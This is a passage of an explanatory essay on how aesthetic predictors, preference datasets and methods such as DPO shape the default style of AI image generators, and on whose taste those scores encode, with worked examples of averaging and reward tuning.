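The Simulacra volunteers did consent. In *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, Biderman describes how they made pictures with early AI generators, including Stable Diffusion, rated them from 1 to 10 and released everything into the public domain. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 per cent of the ratings. The dataset's documentation warns that most users probably lived in the United States and Europe, and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna objected in 2023 that a very select group was setting the standard, and called for ratings from people who don't use image generators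 or even computers.

LAION-Logos was meant to teach the predictor about pictures with text in them. In the sample of rows shown in Hugging Face's *aesthetic logo ratings*, a single account rated nearly every logo. Some entries have a score of −1 on a scale that starts at 1. This presumably means the rater couldn't judge the picture, but the published averages include it as a real score. For example, one logo with scores of 3, 5, −1 and −1 has an average of 1.5.

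Schuhmann's way of combining these sources gave the smaller groups a lot of influence. He used each dataset once, so a Simulacra picture with one vote counted as much as an AVA photograph with two hundred. Simulacra and LAION-Logos together provided about 40 per cent of the training pictures but only about 0.4 per cent of the ratings. Around 300 AI enthusiasts therefore had a large effect on which pictures later models learned from. They were a very narrow public by the test of representation, and they had no authority over how developers would use the scores.

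Schuhmann made the final choices himself. He tried several designs and kept the simple weighted sum because it gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view" when he ranked LAION's pictures. Some other designs matched the raters' scores slightly better. Looking at the results was a reasonable check, because a program can fit contest photographs and logos closely and still do badly on the rest of the web. But it also let one person's taste outweigh a small difference in the data. In an explanatory video that Taylor and colleagues found, he invited others to try larger datasets and newer versions of CLIP. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

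### Why contest scores mislead

LAION describes the predictor's output as an estimate of how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The AVA voters instead judged how good each photograph was as an entry in one of nearly 900 themed contests, according to *NIMA* (2017), which describes another program trained on AVA.

Suppose the winning picture in a photo contest on fear has an average score of 5.8, while the typical entry gets 4.8. In another contest, on sunsets, a middling picture gets 6.0, which is also the contest average. A program trained on the raw averages learns to rate the sunset higher, even though nobody compared the two photographs. Relative to their own contests, the picture of fear is one point above average and the sunset is exactly average, so the picture of fear ranks higher.

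Taylor and colleagues report that AVA's creators found that contests with themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A generator whose training pictures are chosen by a beauty score based on these ratings may therefore be trained on fewer frightening or sad pictures, however good they are. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) also treats contest themes as a strong confounding factor in such datasets. Subtracting each contest's average score would help, but it assumes that every contest attracted equally good photographs.

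Averaging also loses information about disagreement. The votes for about half of the AVA photographs have a standard deviation above 1.4 points, and the photographs that divide voters most tend to be unconventional. *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (2014) explains that AVA kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, along with written comments. The LAION predictor used only the mean, so it does not distinguish an experimental photograph that half the voters loved and half hated from one that everybody found acceptable.

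### Does the score match what people like?

Published tests of the LAION predictor against fresh human ratings are few and small. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, asked online participants how much they liked 20 pictures of buildings. The predictor's scores explained 24 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. The scores stayed between 4.4 and 6.2, while people used more of the scale, as one would expect from a program trained mostly on AVA, where the averages cluster around 5.5. A test with only 20 pictures, all of buildings, can show that the score is related to liking but gives only a rough idea of how closely.

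Offerman also checked whether the wording of the question matters by asking some participants how much they liked a picture and others how aesthetic they found it. The difference was not statistically significant for any picture, but the two largest gaps are suggestive. A picture of a woman beside a building full of bullet holes scored about 1.2 points lower for liking than for aesthetic value, while a wedding scene in front of a fairy-tale palace scored about 1.4 points higher. If larger studies confirmed the pattern, a filter based on liking would remove some pictures because of what they show, even when viewers thought they were beautiful.

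### What developers use instead

Many developers have switched to other predictors, and it has become harder to trace whose taste the scores reflect. *JoyAI-Image*'s second evaluator is ArtiMuse, a model that processes pictures and language together. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) uses a general-purpose AI model, Qwen3-VL, to grade each picture from 0 to 100 on composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression. After removing pictures with faulty text or a poor match to the prompt, the developers keep the top 70 per cent by aesthetic score, those scoring about 74 or higher. A little under half of the pictures pass all three filters.

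*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs no raters. A program similar to CLIP measures how close a picture is to a set of flattering phrases, such as "a beautiful high quality photograph", and how close it is to a set of unflattering ones. With s₊ and s₋ as the average similarity to each set, the score is

aesthetic probability = e^(s₊) ÷ (e^(s₊) + e^(s₋))

The researchers choose the phrases, but the program's standard for "beautiful" comes from the pictures that people on the web described that way. Two of the three flattering phrases refer to a photograph, so paintings may score lower.

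At the other extreme, developers can have people pick the pictures by hand. In 2023, Meta pre-trained its Emu model on 1.1 billion pictures, then fine-tuned it on about 2,000 that annotators had selected for visual quality. That small set was evidently enough to change the look of everything the model drew, as people in Meta's tests found the fine-tuned model's pictures more appealing than the original's about 83 per cent of the time.

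Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is or which visual tradition it belongs to, rather than a better universal score. Developers would then have to say openly what they are selecting for. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) takes a step in that direction under the motto "Annotate rather than filter". The model's developers removed duplicates and AI-generated pictures, which cut the collection from about 5 billion to 3 billion, and then recorded flaws such as watermarks and blurry faces in the captions instead of filtering further. Other people had already filtered some of their sources, so the collection isn't a raw sample of the web. The model still came first in blind human comparisons of posters, infographics and app screens when it and its rivals received the same expanded prompts. The approach also leaves more of the choice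 to the person who writes the prompt, at least for qualities that the captions mention.

Most developers still want a single score for each picture, but some now derive it differently. For *WeLM-Image* (2026), which draws on a pool of 600 million pictures, the developers trained an internal aesthetic model based on Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. A judge picks the better of two pictures, so they don't have to decide what a score of 6 means.

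## How people's choices between pictures retrain a generator

Developers can also use people's choices between pictures to retrain a finished generator. They collect preference pairs, each of which records which of two pictures for the same prompt someone chose. They then fit a reward model to these pairs and adjust the generator to make pictures that the reward model scores highly. A newer method does not use a separate reward model.

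### From a choice to a score

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a website to collect preference pairs. A visitor types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The site replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the visitor keeps choosing until they change the prompt.

Nobody gives these pictures a score, so developers look for scores that would explain the choices. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each picture a score r and assumes that the probability of somebody choosing picture i over picture j is

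P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Two pictures with equal scores each win half the time. A picture that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves these chances unchanged.

To fit a reward model, engineers have a program score both pictures in a pair, use the formula to turn the difference into a probability, and adjust the program to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the program gave to the chosen picture. The penalty is 0.31 if P is 73 per cent and 1.31 if P is 27 per cent. Kirstain and colleagues adapted a version of CLIP in this way to make a reward model called PickScore, with less than an hour of training.

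PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, while random guesses score 56.8 per cent on the same measure. The researchers' friends and colleagues reached 68.0 per cent. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", but only the users knew what picture they had in mind. Near ties make up 14.2 per cent of the Pick-a-Pic comparisons analysed in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

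### Retraining without drifting too far

A generator that only pursues a high score can exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets the price of drifting. The best solution has an exact form, given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

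new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Suppose a generator draws half of its doctors smiling and half of them serious, and the smiling ones score 1 point higher. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that they win 73 per cent of comparisons. The retrained generator would draw them this often:

| β | Smiling doctors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

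At β = 1, the generator draws smiling doctors as often as people chose them. At β = 0.1, it almost never draws serious doctors, even though people chose them in more than a quarter of the comparisons. Engineers set β, so they decide how much the majority's preference reduces the variety of pictures.

The formula multiplies the old probabilities, which also limits what votes can do. If the original generator never draws a certain kind of doctor, no reward can introduce one. If one in every thousand of its portraits shows that kind of doctor, then at β = 1 those portraits would have to win 99.9 per cent of comparisons with the others to make up half of the total. The way the training pictures were filtered therefore still affects what the generator draws after the public has voted.

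Developers can retrain the generator with reinforcement learning. The generator makes pictures, the reward model scores them, and engineers adjust the generator to make more pictures like those that scored highly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure as unstable and computationally demanding. Every update needs new pictures, and engineers have to run several large models at once.

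*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut for language models, known as DPO. It uses the formula for the best solution in reverse, which gives

r = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + constant

The constant is the same for both pictures made from a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one picture's reward from the other's. Engineers can then adjust the generator to make the recorded choices more probable under the formula, without building a reward model first.

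Image generators need one more step, because it is impractical to compute the exact probability of a finished picture. Bram Wallace and colleagues solved this with Diffusion-DPO, which uses denoising errors instead. Engineers add static to the chosen and the rejected picture. Both the generator in training and a frozen copy of the original then predict the static. Let G be the frozen copy's squared error minus the new generator's squared error, so that G is positive when the new generator does better. Slightly simplified from the account in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), the loss for one pair is

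L = −log σ(β × (G_chosen − G_rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The loss falls when the generator improves more on the chosen picture than on the rejected one. It also falls when the generator gets worse at both, but more so at the rejected one, so a low loss doesn't guarantee better pictures.

### Who did the choosing

Researchers have found judges in different ways for four datasets besides Pick-a-Pic. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used choices from the chat history of a Discord server to make the first Human Preference Score. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators hired through a company, and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used a team of contractors. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) combined crowd workers' judgements with choices Midjourney users had made on Discord.

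| Dataset | Who chose | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score, first version | 2,659 Discord users | 25,205 |
| Pick-a-Pic, first training set | 4,375 website visitors | 583,747 |
| ImageReward | trained annotators | 136,892 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 |
| HPSv3 | crowd workers and Midjourney users | 1.17 million |

The Discord users chose between pictures while using a bot to make them, not in a survey. They usually got four pictures per request and picked one for the bot to refine. The most active person made 267 choices, about 1 per cent of the total, so no individual dominated. But all the users belonged to one online community of people who made AI pictures.

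Pick-a-Pic's users were unpaid too, and they agreed to the release of their choices. The researchers recruited them through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and capped each person at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time. Users made an average of 133 choices each. The most active made far more than a casual visitor would, enough for *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) to set aside 50 pairs from each of the top 631 users and still have others left to train on. The choices are more clearly concentrated by prompt than by user. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 4.7 per cent of the distinct prompts, each appearing more than 50 times, accounted for 34.9 per cent of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight when they trained PickScore.

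Researchers know more about paid annotators, but there may be very few of them. For the training set of Human Preference Score v2, one annotator ranked each group of four pictures, and each ranking counted as six choices between pairs. The team had 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers. If the labellers shared the work equally, each supplied about 12,900 of the 645,090 training choices. For HPSv3, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. Of these annotators, 56 per cent were women and 89 per cent were aged between 18 and 40.

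The papers give little information about annotators' pay or country. Xu, Liu and colleagues say they paid wages at "legal market prices" and that 95.8 per cent of their annotators had at least a college-level education. The annotator profiles in these papers include details such as gender, age, education and occupation, but not country. The research teams were mainly in Beijing and Hong Kong, so many of the annotators may have been Chinese.

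A reward model's predictions depend on which group's choices it learns from. Ma and colleagues trained the same program separately on different datasets. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6 per cent of the choices in Pick-a-Pic but only 61.0 per cent of those in ImageReward. The version trained on ImageReward predicted 64.4 per cent of the choices in Pick-a-Pic and 65.5 per cent of those in ImageReward. The datasets also differ in their prompts, pictures and instructions, so different tastes may explain only part of the gap. Still, a "human preference" score evidently doesn't measure a single preference that all these groups share.

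### Do the choices change the pictures?

The first results came in 2023, when Wu, Sun and colleagues used their reward model to sort generated pictures into good and bad. They added "Weird image." to the start of the bad pictures' captions and fine-tuned the generator on both kinds. The phrase could then serve as a negative prompt, which steers the generator away from what it describes. People in their tests preferred the fine-tuned generator's pictures.

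Xu, Liu and colleagues used their ImageReward scores to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4 directly. People preferred the retrained model to the original in 58.8 per cent of comparisons on prompts from real users. A rival method using the same reward model did no better or worse than the original after one round of training, and after three rounds its pictures won only 21 per cent of comparisons with the original. Training with a good reward model can therefore still produce a bad generator if it goes too far, although the researchers were testing a competitor's method against their own.

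People's choices also seem to be a better guide than the LAION beauty score. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt and used each scoring program to select one. Judges preferred PickScore's selection to the LAION predictor's 85.1 per cent of the time, partly because the LAION predictor, unlike PickScore, doesn't use the prompt.

Many of the published win rates for DPO come from programs rather than people. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) includes one comparison in which Diffusion-DPO beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 77.5 per cent of cases when PickScore scored the images, but in only 57.8 per cent when CLIP did. The higher figure is partly circular because PickScore and the retrained generator both learned from Pick-a-Pic.

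Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *ToPO*. They retrained Stable Diffusion XL on Pick-a-Pic choices and asked 16 people to compare the retrained model's pictures with the original's, without revealing which model had made them. The retrained model won 66.0 per cent of comparisons overall, 67.3 per cent for following the prompt and 73.3 per cent for visual appeal. The panel was small and the base model dates from 2023, but Ban and colleagues' gains on FLUX.2 with votes from Arena show that this form of public input can also improve a much newer generator.

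*ToPO* also addresses a basic weakness of preference pairs, which record what people chose but not why. Suppose somebody asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest and picks the picture where the number is legible. Ordinary DPO also rewards that picture's background, pose and lighting. *ToPO* gives more weight to regions that differ between the two pictures and correspond to words in the prompt. This should help with the number 42, but not with the face of "a doctor", because the face is part of the doctor the user asked for.

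Raising a picture's score can cause large unintended changes. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) raised scores by adjusting only the starting static, not the generators. When they used PickScore, the share of pictures that software flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points among pictures of women and 7 among those of men. When they used ImageReward or the Human Preference Score, more than 80 per cent of the pictures that first showed a Black person were classified by software as showing a white person afterwards, although the prompts didn't mention race.

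These experiments used small, fast generators and optimised them more directly than most retraining does, so finished products may not change as much. The direction of the change is still informative, because retraining pushes towards the same scores. PickScore's result may partly reflect the prompts its users wrote. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that fine-tuning with PickScore may make unsafe pictures more common even for harmless prompts, and contrasts it with Human Preference Score v2, whose developers used ChatGPT to clean up the prompts.

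In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew faces that were younger, more feminine and, according to a program, more attractive after three rounds of fine-tuning with a Human Preference Score. The researchers also adjusted the random noise from which image generation starts, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The average attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reward for attractive faces had outweighed the prompt.

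### Midjourney's rating rounds

Before releasing version 7, Midjourney asked its own users to choose between pictures in several rounds of voting. The first round was mainly for learning what is "bad" and the second for learning what is "good", according to the company's call for votes, *V7 Rating Party*. In the third, Midjourney showed pairs of pictures in very different styles to calibrate the system that adapts pictures to each user's taste.

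In the second and third rounds, users saw two pictures and picked the one they found "more beautiful", or skipped the pair. The pictures came from random prompts that other users had written. People who wrote many prompts may have indirectly influenced the results, because their subjects were more likely to appear in the pairs.

The company also asked voters to fill in a demographic survey, which it said would help balance the default style across the types of people in its community. If men cast 80 per cent of the votes but make up 60 per cent of users, Midjourney could count each man's vote as 0.75 and each woman's as 2 to match its membership. It could instead give men and women equal influence, which would produce a different default. Midjourney didn't explain in its calls for votes which kind of balance it meant. Neither kind would represent people who don't use Midjourney, including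 those who left because they disliked its style.

Users' ratings also went into version 8.2, but it's unclear whether a survey still adjusts the default.

### Votes on public comparison sites

Arena turns its visitors' votes into Elo ratings, which are based on the same idea as the Bradley–Terry formula but use a different scale. A one-point lead in Bradley–Terry scores equals a lead of about 174 Elo points.

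Votes can influence later models directly when developers train on them, as Ban and colleagues did. They can also affect which version a company releases. Companies use rankings based on these votes to show that their models are among the best, so they have a reason to favour whichever candidate wins votes. Outsiders can't easily tell how often a ranking decides which version is released, because companies seldom explain why they held one back.

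In Pick-a-Pic, for example, Kirstain and colleagues used people's votes to compare settings of an early Stable Diffusion XL, and found that pictures made with a guidance scale of 9 usually beat those made with a scale of 3. They also ranked nine versions of three generators with FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. This ranking was almost the reverse of the human one, with a correlation of −0.90. A developer who chooses by votes may therefore release a different version than one who chooses by FID.

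In Kim and colleagues' tests of FLUX.2, high guidance made male-dominated jobs look even more male. People who choose high-guidance pictures for their colour and sharpness may therefore also be selecting for more male engineers, though they couldn't notice this from any single pair of pictures.

Attractive faces can distort a ranking too. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 people ranked faces they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from the rankings. When they matched attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, enough to win roughly two-thirds of contests. Real faces led by only about 12 points when they were the more attractive ones, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation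 shows that a company could climb a leaderboard by making its generator draw more attractive people, but it doesn't show that any company has done so.

### Who sets the question

People who choose between pictures rarely set the criteria they judge by. ImageReward's annotators had to follow a written guide in which avoiding harm usually outranked matching the prompt. The guide counted pictures that cause "psychological discomfort" as harmful, so a user who asks for a frightening scene might want a picture that ranks low under these rules. It also gave a picture of someone eating noodles with their hands as an example of an error, on the grounds that people use utensils. Annotators applied both rules in the same ranking as sharpness and composition, and the reward model learns a single score from those rankings.

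Researchers can also set the standard by choosing the judges. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and other annotators. For HPSv3, applicants had to match at least 16 of 20 answers based on the judgements of 20 professional artists. Ma and colleagues then trained on the crowd workers' pairs only where the workers agreed strongly enough to give a confidence level above 95 per cent. Such checks remove careless work, but also pictures that divide opinion and people with unusual taste.

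A small change in the wording of the question affects how people rank pictures. In the study of attractive faces, some people ranked pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Both groups favoured faces they found attractive, but the second group did so more strongly. Midjourney's question about which picture is "more beautiful" is closer to the second wording. Its users could skip a pair or report an unsafe picture, but they could not vote for a different question. None of these projects passes the test of authority, since the developers wrote the questions and were free to ignore the answers.

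## What happens when many tastes are averaged

A reward model gives each picture one score, however much the people whose choices trained it disagreed. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled choices ranks the options by average win rate, which is how often people would choose each one over another option drawn at random. Voting theorists call this rule a Borda count. With three candidates, it gives the same ranking as awarding two points for every first choice, one for every second choice and none for a last.

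The proof rests on a property of the fit. At the best fit, leaving aside a small correction, the wins that the formula predicts for a picture add up to the wins that people gave it:

Σ_j P(i over j) = Σ_j w_ij

Here w_ij is the share of people who choose picture i over picture j. If i has a higher score than k, the formula gives i a better chance than k against every opponent. This makes the left side larger for i than for k, so the right side must be larger too, which means i has the higher average win rate.

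The theorem assumes unlimited choices, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a program that can give any picture any score, and a small penalty on large scores. Real projects meet these conditions only roughly. Pick-a-Pic kept the winning picture on the screen, so popular pictures were compared with more alternatives than unpopular ones. A reward model built on CLIP can't score each picture independently, because pictures with similar coordinates get similar scores. Average win rate is still the best short description of what pooling does.

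### Ten people and three pictures

Suppose ten people compare three portraits of a doctor. A is a stark black-and-white photograph, B is a bright cartoon, and C is a pleasant studio shot.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

C beats both A and B by six votes to four, and A beats B by the same margin. Only two of the ten people like C best, but it comes first, with an average win rate of 60 per cent, against 50 for A and 40 for B. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for C, 0 for A and −0.27 for B.

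If a generator draws the three kinds of portrait equally often and engineers retrain it on these scores, C's share rises from a third to about 43 per cent at β = 1, the mild setting from the previous section. At β = 0.1, C takes about 93 per cent, A about 6 per cent and B less than half a per cent. At the second setting, C's narrow lead in the votes gives it nearly all the portraits, and eight of the ten people mostly see their second choice.

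If the hospital needed one portrait for its lobby, C would be a fair compromise. Nobody ranks it last, while four people rank A last and six rank B last. But a generator makes a new picture for every request, so it could draw A for the first four people, B for the next four and C for the last two, giving everyone their first choice. Developers can already do something like this. The method in *PIPE*, for example, adjusts a generator to a record of each user's choices.

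Ranking pictures by average win rate can also produce a different winner from majority rule. Suppose six people rank the pictures A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by six to four, and B beats C by ten to nil. B's average win rate is 70 per cent and A's is 60, so B comes first. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won. Whoever chooses the pictures to compare can therefore affect which one wins, even without voting.

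Choices between pictures also don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information. A chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices would leave it out, although including it would do more good overall. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, however many there are. They propose a reward model that gives each option a range of scores instead of one number, so that developers can at least see where people may disagree.

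### Asking for an ugly picture

An average taste does more harm if it overrides what a user has asked for. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Position*, using 300 captions of ordinary photographs. They had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite each caption to request several qualities that raters usually mark down, such as murky light, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. One rewritten prompt asks for a red double-decker bus that is barely visible on a dark street and evokes loneliness. Ten generators then drew one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version.

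The researchers gave reward models the rewritten prompt and both pictures, to find out whether the higher score went to the picture that fitted the prompt better. They compared the results with those of plain CLIP, which several of these reward models started from:

| Program | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| CLIP, with no training on preferences | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| Human Preference Score, first version | 84% |
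| ImageReward | 76% |
| Human Preference Score v2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

CLIP's result suggests that the prompts were not too complicated for such programs. However, the other published figures imply that the picture from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs, so a program that always chose that picture would have done about as well as CLIP. On a second measure that allows for this imbalance, where guessing scores 0.5, CLIP reached 0.81 and HPSv3 only 0.385. HPSv3 therefore tended to favour the conventional picture even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

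Generators retrained on such scores can have the same fault. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 Dev that ByteDance's researchers retrained mainly on Human Preference Score v2.1 and a CLIP score. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better, and sometimes worse, than its picture from the ordinary caption. The rewritten prompts asked for something that the HPSv3 quality score penalises, so a large drop in that score is a good sign. The score fell by 3.2 points for FLUX.1 Dev's pictures but by only 1.1 for DanceFlux's.

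The pattern was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A version retrained on PickScore had a success rate not significantly lower than the original's, although its pictures were still more conventionally attractive. Preference training evidently doesn't have to reduce a model's ability to follow prompts as much as it did in DanceFlux.

The conference poster for Guo, Qian and colleagues' *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026) adds a test of emotions. The researchers edited faces to look happy, angry, afraid or sad, and tested whether the programs could identify the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the angry face over the happy one only 19 per cent of the time. It scored 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness, still worse than chance. BLIP, which matches text to pictures but has no preference training, scored 96 per cent for anger, 79 for fear and 95 for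 sadness.

This is one way a judgement about looks can become a judgement about content. The poster also compares pictures from prompts with a political message, including a kneeling soldier under a blood-red sky and a masked child by a polluted river. Guo and colleagues argue that DanceFlux's polished style removed the criticism, while another FLUX model kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher in all 20 reported pairs. That result is partly circular, because DanceFlux learned from an earlier version of the same score. The claim about lost criticism depends on the researchers' own reading of the pictures.

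Famous paintings also scored low. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2 on HPSv3 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.7, while ordinary pictures from Google's Nano Banana averaged 12.1. About 10,000 real artworks also scored significantly lower than AI-generated pictures, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. Reward models learn mostly from photographs and AI-generated pictures, so unfamiliarity may explain much of this. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause matters little if retraining on the score steers generators away from these styles. Their argument is reasonable, but low scores for old paintings don't by themselves show that a generator can no longer imitate them.

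The study relies heavily on a Qwen language model that both wrote the prompts and judged which picture fitted them, so it may have rewarded features that it tends to describe. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones and found an agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second language model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with Qwen in 85 per cent of pairs. Errors of that size could change the order of programs with similar results, but they can't explain a gap of 53 percentage points between CLIP and HPSv3. The prompts are a better reason for caution. They combine defects in a way that few users would, so the failure rates may not apply to an ordinary request for a sad or grainy picture.

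Nano Banana could make both polished pictures and deliberately unpleasant ones, which shows that the narrowing is avoidable. Its average HPSv3 score fell from 12.1 on the ordinary captions to 2.7 on the rewritten ones, by far the largest drop of the ten generators. Google hasn't explained what it did differently. The researchers repeated any request that failed to produce a picture, so refusals don't appear in the results.

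### The "AI look" and one deliberate taste

Many people recognise AI pictures by a shared style. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) lists its features as shiny surfaces, bright light, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related effect in experiments, where generators trained hard on a reward model can end up producing a single style or overexposed pictures. It attributes this to biases in the reward model and proposes a correction to the score that keeps more variety.

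Krea, a company that makes AI image tools, set out to remove the look in July 2025 with its FLUX.1 Krea model. It partly blamed the LAION aesthetic predictor in a published explanation, which *the rise of opinionated models* quotes at length. Krea found that the predictor favoured women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. The finding about women agrees with the audit described earlier. Krea also argued that developers had concentrated on measurable skills, such as drawing the right number of fingers, and neglected style.

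More judges and more varied data help an image model with legible text or correct anatomy, where there is a right answer, but people's tastes differ. A model can learn to please a user who loves high-fashion photography or one who loves minimalist drawings. Krea's main argument is that a model trained on both users' choices ends up with too little of either style to satisfy anyone.

Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that Krea found public preference datasets brought in symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. Krea therefore trained its model on one deliberately chosen taste. Black Forest Labs supplied an early version of FLUX that had not yet gone through the usual fine-tuning. Krea's team then chose pictures that met its own standard, according to the summary in *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*,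 and collected preferences from annotators who knew the model's weaknesses. The team used fewer than a million examples.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests, so a model shaped by a narrow group of judges also appealed to a wider group. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, it followed the unconventional prompts better than any other FLUX model. The researchers suggest that its specialised training may have preserved more of the original flexibility. But the model also started from a less processed base than the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Krea's taste from that of the starting point.

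The taste belonged to Krea's staff and the annotators they picked. This group was even less representative than the narrow publics that earlier reward models learned from, and users had no authority over the standard. Krea was at least open about having a standard. A person who dislikes one company's declared taste can look for another model, which is harder when every model has the same unstated taste. But this helps only if there are many distinctive models and users know how they differ. Krea says FLUX.1 Krea is no longer available in its own product.

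The company's aim has since changed. In announcing Krea 2, Krea (2026) described most image models as "polished, safe, and nice" and promised an "unopinionated" medium. Users can supply pictures to show a style, mix styles and set how much the results vary. In the *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that they used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, and that they kept AI-generated pictures out of pre-training because even a small proportion biased the model's output.

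Even so, the company collected all its human preference judgements in house. Its developers also struggled to keep the variety they wanted. Krea 2 comes with a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones, and training that model on picture scores pushed it towards a single "house style". The developers had to add a reward for variety among pictures made from the same prompt, and when they gave that reward too little weight, the variety quickly disappeared. A company that wants to offer many styles may therefore have to work against its own quality score throughout training.

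### The case for a popular default

A generator must have some default, and without information about the user, a picture that most people like and few dislike is a sensible guess. In the worked example, a stranger who asks for a portrait of a doctor should probably get C. In the trials in the previous section, people often preferred the pictures of retrained generators to those of the originals, so a popular style gives many users something they want.

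Reliability is another advantage. In a talk written up as *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (AI Engineer, 2026), Krea's Sangwu Lee compared his company's model with Google's Nano Banana Pro and the image model in ChatGPT. For the prompt "burning skull", the ChatGPT model gave four similar orange skulls, all acceptable. Lee suggested that large companies had narrowed their models to make them consistent, because the safest way to draw a person is to put an average-looking one in the middle of the frame. Yet he called such models an excellent solution for somebody who wants a poster or a birthday card. They are less useful to a design studio that doesn't yet know what it wants. Lee was promoting a rival product, and one prompt is only an illustration.

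Guo and colleagues accept part of this defence. They agree that a system may follow general preferences by default, but object when it does so against an explicit request. Nano Banana's results suggest that a company can keep a popular default and still follow unusual prompts. Those results don't resolve Lee's complaint, which is about how little the pictures vary when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

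A model that obeys unusual prompts also helps only the people who write them. *The rise of opinionated models* points out that few people will learn the prompting or fine-tuning needed to escape the AI look. A later section discusses the moral question of whether a majority is entitled to set the default for everyone else.

### When favourites become training data

The defence of a popular default also assumes that people's preferences existed before the generator. That becomes doubtful if each new model learns from pictures that users of the last one selected. Midjourney, for example, used to offer four pictures for a prompt and let the user enlarge a favourite, and the research dataset JourneyDB collected only the enlarged ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers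 repeatedly train on such favourites.

In their model, the generator makes several candidates, a user picks one by the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two pictures, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. If the number of candidates is very large, one round gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r)

and t rounds give

probability after t rounds ∝ original probability × exp(t × r)

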